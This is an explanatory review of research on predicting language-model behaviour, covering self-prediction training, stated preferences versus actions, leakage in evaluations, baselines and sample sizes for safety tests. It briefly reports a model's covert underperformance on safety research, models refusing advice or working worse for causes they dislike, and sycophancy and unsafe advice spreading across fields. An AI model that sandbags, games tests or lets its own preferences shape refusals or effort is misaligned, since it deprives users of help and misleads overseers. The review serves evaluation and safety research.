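A training experiment by Blandfort and Pawar also suggests that these are separate abilities. They trained four models to predict properties of their own next answer to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but the average correlation between its self-reported and measured behaviour rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that a model's activations already contain its upcoming answer as it reads the prompt, but that nothing in a single run represents how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. They did not examine the activations to test this.

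The subject matter may also explain some of the difference. Most of Mayne and colleagues' questions give a model no reason to make itself look good, while many of Blandfort and Pawar's ask it to admit to misconduct. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models were also poor at saying which exam subjects they were good at, with a correlation of 0.06.

The two studies agree that most of what is useful in a model's self-description is not specific to that model. Other models' explanations are nearly as good as its own, and asking about AI agents in general works as well as asking about the model. Explanations of single decisions therefore don't yet offer a way to measure idiosyncrasy by topic. A tester could perhaps derive a profile from a model's explanations of many decisions, but would first have to measure those decisions, and could then estimate the rates directly.

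### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Asking what a model prefers might work better than asking how often it would do something. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested this with five leading models, which they don't name, and 72 entities to which a user might donate money. They asked each model which of two entities it preferred, for every possible pair, and ranked the entities by the results. In separate conversations, they then measured three kinds of behaviour:

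- **Advice.** When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models recommended the ones they preferred. The rankings from preferences and advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.
- **Refusals.** The models often declined to give this advice, and they declined more often for entities they liked less. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.83.
- **Quality of work.** The user needed correct answers to reading questions to win a donation for an entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the entity, one tended slightly the other way, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect of preferences.

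Preferences therefore predicted behaviour best when the behaviour was close to restating the preference. For example, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. This fits Hung's finding that two instruments in which models chose between described states agreed almost perfectly, while games with points gave quite different rankings.

Other studies show a similar gap between what models say and what they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), preferences estimated from some of the choices seven models made predicted their other choices of the same kind with 94 per cent accuracy on average, but the researchers report a gap between those preferences and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the outcomes of games with predictions based on preferences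 that models had expressed outside the games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the size of such gaps depends partly on how researchers ask, since most studies force a choice between two options.

High correlations also don't show that a model's preferences are its own. The forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that the models tested had broadly similar preferences, such as saving more lives rather than fewer. If the five models in Slama and colleagues' study also largely agree, a model's donation advice might be nearly as predictable from another model's stated preferences as from its own. Blandfort and Pawar likewise criticise earlier research on stated preferences in general for lacking a comparison with predictions made without consulting the target model.

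### Why training a model to predict itself moves the target

Models might describe themselves better if developers trained them to. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with a quirk that varies widely between models. They measured, in 151 categories of questions, how much more readily a model affirms something when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". They then trained four models to state how often they answer "yes" to questions like a few given examples, and tested them on 40 categories left out of training.

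The same weights produce a model's self-descriptions and its behaviour, so training that changes one is likely to change the other. Blandfort and Pawar therefore measured the models' behaviour again after training. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with its behaviour. The last column is the average change in the quirk itself, on a scale where 0.1 is 10 percentage points.

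| Model | Before training | After training, compared with new behaviour | After training, compared with old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting this quirk, even in categories they had not seen in training, so a model can learn about some of its own idiosyncrasies. But the training data described each model as it was before training, and Qwen's predictions afterwards fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Retraining on fresh measurements would update the description, but could change the behaviour again. The process settles only when a round of training leaves the behaviour unchanged, which Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed point.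 Gemma nearly reached a fixed point in a single round.

Llama's behaviour changed the most, and its predictions fitted its new behaviour much better than its old behaviour. This seems to conflict with the paper's interpretation that Llama was partly describing its former self. Llama's behaviour may instead have moved towards its self-description, although the table can't show why.

A change in behaviour can also make self-knowledge appear to improve more than it has. After the training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the cross-model mean's correlation with Gemma's behaviour also rose, by 0.12, although that mean uses no information from Gemma. The training had made Gemma more like other models and therefore easier to predict. Subtracting this effect leaves a gain of 0.29. Self-reports about exam accuracy and sycophancy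 did not improve consistently across the four models.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success training models to predict single decisions. They showed two Qwen models their own earlier answers and trained them to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would have changed their behaviour. In one test, the user had added an opinion to a story about a personal conflict. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict, and the larger one always predicted that it wouldn't. After training on other kinds of edits, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had made a difference and 9 per cent of those where it had not. The larger model still almost always predicted no change.

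Training models to write full explanations of their behaviour worked less well. This helped weak predictor models but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific claims that were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B's behaviour nearly fixed during training by adding a penalty for differences between its ordinary answers and the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A developer can therefore avoid most of the drift, at least for this kind of training. But the model's predictions of its own behaviour didn't improve, so avoiding drift is not enough by itself to improve them.

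The drift matters less if the target model doesn't have to make the prediction. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, and Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. The same was true with the roles reversed. They cite another study that found an advantage for self-prediction in the same two models, but its test was narrower and used only planted hints. If the advantage is small or absent, a developer can train a separate model on the target's record, as Levy and colleagues did with their forecasters, and leave the target unchanged.

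## How should a method that claims to predict behaviour be tested?

A method can predict behaviour well in a test and still fail on a new model. It may have learned from a near copy of the tested model, or it may capture only what all models have in common. Neither helps predict the idiosyncrasies of a new model, so a good test has to keep both from inflating the score.

### What to hold out

Each behaviour rate describes one model on one topic, and either the model or the topic can be new to the method. For example, the method might have to predict how often model A refuses chemistry requests.

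| Results the method has already seen | What a good score shows |
|---|---|
| A on other topics, and other models on chemistry | It can fill gaps in a table of results |
| Other models on chemistry, but nothing on A | It can predict a new model on familiar topics |
| A on other topics, but no model on chemistry | It can predict a familiar model on a new topic |
| Nothing on A, and no model on chemistry | It can predict a new model on a new topic |

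Testing a method on a new model and a new topic together rules out two shortcuts. If only the model is new, the method can succeed by repeating the pattern that models share. If only the topic is new, it can get close by repeating the model's average rate. Testing on both is also closest to what a developer faces before a release.

Researchers who predict whether two proteins interact have the same problem. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte, which scores test pairs separately according to whether the training data included both proteins, one or neither. For language models, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the test in the last row of the table. It predicts how accuracy develops during training, and one of its tests withheld 13 of 66 tasks as well as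 the training runs to be predicted. However, the method was given the first fifth of each new run, so the model was not completely new to it.

Holding out a model helps little if a near copy of it stays in the method's training data. In the experiments with 150 small models, two that shared a pretraining run and post-training examples had almost identical refusal profiles. A tester should therefore remove every model built on the same base, but names are an unreliable way to identify them. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) assigned models to families by name, so fine-tuned versions with uninformative names stayed in the training data.

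The effect of leaving a model's relatives out of the training data varies. In the same study, predictions explained 32 per cent of the variance in scores for one held-out family of text-embedding models and 87 per cent for another. *ModelLens* (2026), a method for recommending models for a task, did about as well on one measure without the newest families in its training data (0.775) as with them (0.767). Nobody can know the effect in advance, so a tester has to run the stricter test.

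### How much a relative can inflate a score

The clearest example of such leakage comes from forecasts of training rather than behaviour. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first 20 per cent of a training run and asked them to predict the rest of a curve, such as the fall in the model's prediction error. The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than repeating the last observed value.

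Developers often train models in sweeps, which are groups of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate. One predictor, NCPL, had a skill of 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the test run's sweep. Removing the whole sweep family from the training data lowered its skill to 0.28. A curve fitter that used no data from related runs scored 0.62. Leakage from related runs thus made NCPL look better than the curve fitter, although it was much worse on sweeps absent from its training data.

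The figure of 0.28 is partly due to chance. Skill was higher, at 0.46, when Zhao and colleagues applied a stricter test by removing everything from the test run's source. For three of the five groups of test runs, the two versions of NCPL had learned from identical data, so they differed only through random variation in training. Averaging their errors in those groups gives almost equal skill for the two hold-outs, at 0.37 and 0.39. A fall from 0.79 to about 0.37 is still large, but some of it may come from having less data to learn from, because removing the sweep families took away 82 per cent of the runs available for training and validation.

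Information about the test can also leak into a method through its settings. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) predicts when changes to a prompt cause errors. Its test holds out a whole family of changes and every variant of the test questions. But its researchers had already used results on the same exam to choose which of the model's layers to read, and they acknowledge that the test is therefore not fully external.

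Blandfort and Pawar used separate topics for development and testing, which guards against findings that hold only on the development topics. On those topics, models seemed to predict themselves better than they predicted other models, mainly for forbidden tools and exam accuracy. On the test topics, that advantage was −0.11 for forbidden tools and 0.03 for exam accuracy.

### What the method has to beat

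A score means little without simple alternatives to compare it with, and each alternative guards against a different mistake:

- **A constant guess** gives the same rate for every topic. If a model almost never misbehaves, guessing 1 per cent everywhere produces a tiny error, so a small error alone is no achievement.
- **The cross-model mean** captures what models share. A method that does no better has found nothing particular to the target model.
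- **The same question about AI in general** shows whether a model's answer about itself contains more than common knowledge about AI systems. It is also available for a topic on which nobody has measured any model, where no cross-model mean exists.

Some established methods do little or no better than a cross-model mean. Hu and colleagues included a baseline that is in effect such a mean, because it predicts each task's average accuracy in the training data. On MMLU, its average error was 3.9 percentage points. A widely used scaling formula had an error of 3.6 points and a more flexible formula had 4.0, even though both were given the new model's true average prediction error at the point being forecast. Hu and colleagues' own method had an error of 2.0 points.

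Self-descriptions do badly in the last comparison. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' answers about AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour better (with a correlation of 0.16) than their answers about themselves did, even when they had only a description of the situation.

### Rank, size and direction

A prediction can rank topics correctly and still be far off on every one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the side effects of training data before training. Their data looked harmless but could shift a model's favourite animal, leader or place. They averaged the model's internal activations over the training examples, multiplied the average by a scaling factor, and added the result to the activations while the model, not yet trained on the data, answered test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target, in per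 cent.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The published figures support very different verdicts, depending on how one scores them:

- The predicted changes are in exactly the right order, from Reagan's, the largest rise, to New York's. With four targets, that would happen by chance one time in 24.
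- The average error is 40.5 points, not much better than the 46.0 points for guessing that nothing will change.
- The average signed error is only +0.2 points, because the prediction for Reagan was 76 points too low and the one for New York 80 points too high.

The method predicted that the rates for all four targets would rise, and three did. Assuming that every rate would rise would have been just as accurate. New York's rate fell, but it also fell sharply after training on ordinary comparison data, so its fall probably has little to do with the hidden bias.

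On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the predicted rate for pandas was 23.2 per cent and the measured rate was 63.4 per cent. A developer willing to accept any rate up to 30 per cent would have wrongly approved the data.

The prediction also depends on the scaling factor. When Wang and colleagues used four training examples about Reagan, factors of 1, 2 and 3 gave predictions of 15.6, 17.6 and 0 per cent. For their main results, they tried factors from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the measured rate, they could only have chosen the factor after training. A fair test would use some datasets to choose the factor and others to score the method.

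Even measures of size can give different results. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often they did so in others, such as home repairs. They converted the rates with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent much as the logit does. When the converted rates in one field were plotted against those in another, the points lay close to a straight line that was nearly the same for all five models. The line explained about 90 per cent or more of the variance in the 14 pairs of fields in their main analysis.

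They then left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the others and predicted the missing model:

| Behaviour | Variance explained, model left out | Variance explained, family left out | Typical error, model left out | Typical error, family left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 67% | 65% | 10.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 94% | 92% | 9.9 points | 10.6 points |

Sycophancy looks much more predictable when measured by variance explained, but the errors in percentage points are almost the same. The share of variance explained depends on how widely the model's rates vary as well as on how accurate the predictions are. The lowest score was −6.81, for OLMo-3-7B's unsafe cooking advice, which is far worse than always guessing the correct average. The typical error there was 14.3 percentage points, and the score was so low mainly because the model's rates hardly varied.

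### How many answers it takes

To check a prediction for one topic, a tester needs a precise measurement on that topic. The number of answers n needed from each of two models, to tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance (the *power*) of detecting a real difference. For rates of 30 and 40 per cent,

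n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 350

With 20 topics and about 350 answers on each, a test needs about 7,000 answers per model. The answers must be independent, so they should come from different questions rather than repeats of a few. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure similar to the 350, 393 per group, for a slightly smaller difference.

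Smaller differences take many more answers to detect. Telling 30 from 35 per cent takes almost 1,400 answers per topic. Testing 20 topics at the 5 per cent level produces one false alarm on average when the models don't differ. Lowering the level to 0.25 per cent for each topic keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5 per cent, but detecting the original 10-point difference then takes about 670 answers per topic.

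Giving both models the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions a tester needs, because only those on which the models behave differently affect the comparison. If the models' answers were unrelated, they would differ on 46 per cent of questions, and the tester would still need about 350. If they differ on only 20 per cent, about 150 are enough.

Small tests can't support comparisons by topic even with this saving. *PolyRoute* (2026) covers 12 languages with about 26 questions in each. If two systems differ on a quarter of those questions, the gap in accuracy has to be about 34 points before the test can reliably detect it at the 1 per cent level. The researchers therefore don't rank systems by language.

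### Spending a limited budget

One way to shorten a test is to keep only the questions on which models disagree most. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) reduced MMLU from about 14,000 questions to the 100 on which older models' answers varied most, then estimated a newer model's full score by comparing its answers with those of the older models. The average error was 1.07 percentage points, compared with 3.45 for the plain score on 100 random questions.

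More than half of the improvement came from the comparison with older models, which reduced the error to 1.81 points even with random questions. That comparison needs many older models. The correlation between estimated and true rankings was 0.987 with 382 of them but 0.787 with ten, and tests of conduct often cover no more than a dozen models. DISCO also needs questions with fixed answer options, and it estimates one overall score rather than a profile. Random questions are a reasonable fallback, although *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that their results are unstable.

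A tester can also vary the number of questions per topic. The classical rule, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) adapts to testing models, is to sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. A behaviour that occurs half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that occurs 2 per cent of the time has 0.14, so the first topic would get about 3.6 times as many questions if the topics are the same size. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), an approximation of this rule gave about 84 per cent of the squared error of simple random sampling, while sampling equally from each group gave 91 per cent.

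The rule minimises the error of the overall average, so it gives few questions to a topic where a dangerous behaviour is rare. For predicting profiles, it makes more sense to ask more questions on topics where models disagree, because where they agree, the cross-model mean is already a good guess and a new measurement will usually change it little.

Every topic should get some test questions, because a new model may be the first to behave unusually on a topic. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's record gave no reason to test whether GPT-6 Astra would do worse work on safety research. A sensible plan is to start with a small random sample of questions from every topic, then add more where older models disagree or the new model doesn't behave as predicted.

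### Judging a new version by its predecessor

The reason for this practice is that versions of a model are often very similar. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for example, refused almost exactly the same biology requests. When a model's behaviour can't be measured directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend trusting measurements of a closely related model, or a question about AI in general, more than the model's own assurances.

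Models that are similar on one behaviour may still differ on another, as Astra's covert underperformance showed. A few measurements of the new model help a lot. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a small initial test of a new model improved predictions of its benchmark scores more than adding more old models did.

Finding no significant difference between two versions is also weak evidence that nothing changed, since a small test would miss most changes. A better test is whether the difference lies within a chosen margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that the number of questions needed depends on how often the two versions disagree, not on how hard the questions are. By the standard formula, if the versions disagree on 10 per cent of questions and their true rates are equal, it takes about 2,100 questions to show that the rates are within 2 percentage points, and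 about 340 to show that they are within 5.

A company with several past releases can test whether earlier versions help predict later ones. It can predict each version's profile from the version before, and compare the errors with those from using the average of other companies' models. If the errors are no smaller, using the previous version has no advantage for that behaviour.

### Studying small models in place of large ones

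Small models need so little compute that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impractical on large ones, such as training dozens of copies to see what effect chance has. Some results also carry over to larger models. Hu and colleagues trained their predictor on runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion weights, and it still outperformed the alternatives on models with up to 12 billion. However, the predictor was given data from the early part of each large model's training, and it predicted accuracy rather than behaviour.

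Small models are better for finding out what can happen than for predicting where a particular large model will misbehave. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, compared training only a model's first three layers with training only its last three. Among pairs of runs where both versions gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the trained field, training the last layers typically led to 28 points less unsafe advice in other fields. The choice of layers made little difference to how sycophancy spread.

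A developer could reasonably try this on a large model to limit unsafe advice, but would have to check that it works at that size, because the largest model in the study had only 14 billion weights. The five models also differed. When the researchers trained them on extreme sports, the slope of the line for unsafe medical advice was 0.16 for OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four. A study that used only OLMo would have greatly underestimated how far the behaviour spreads.

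Before relying on small models, a developer should therefore test small models from several families, write down what the results imply for the large model, and measure the large model on at least a few topics.

### Releasing a model on a single safety score

A single score with a limit fixed in advance is simple, and it leaves a company less room to explain away a bad result. It is also more precise than separate scores for each topic. With 7,000 answers split evenly across 20 topics and a rate near 35 per cent, the margin of error is about 1 point for the overall rate but about 5 points for each topic.

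For rare harms, even the overall score may be too imprecise to compare models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the chance that each of eight safety tests would detect a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The chances ranged from 15 to 59 per cent, and reaching 80 per cent would take almost 3,700 prompts per model, even if the tester looked only for an improvement. Setting an upper limit on one model's rate takes fewer prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to 400 randomly chosen prompts, its rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.75 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

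The main weakness of a single score is that it can hide a serious problem on one topic. Suppose a company tests a model with 400 prompts, 20 on each of 20 topics, and will release it if no more than 1 per cent of the answers are harmful. The model could give four harmful answers and still pass. But if all four are on the same topic, the model gave harmful answers to a fifth of the prompts on that topic. If harm were equally likely on every topic, four harmful answers would all fall on one topic only about once in 8,000 tests.

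Reporting the same answers by topic would reveal the problem without collecting any more answers. The company could keep its overall limit and add one for each topic. It should then retest the worst topics with new prompts, because the highest of 20 measured rates is likely to be above that topic's true rate by chance.
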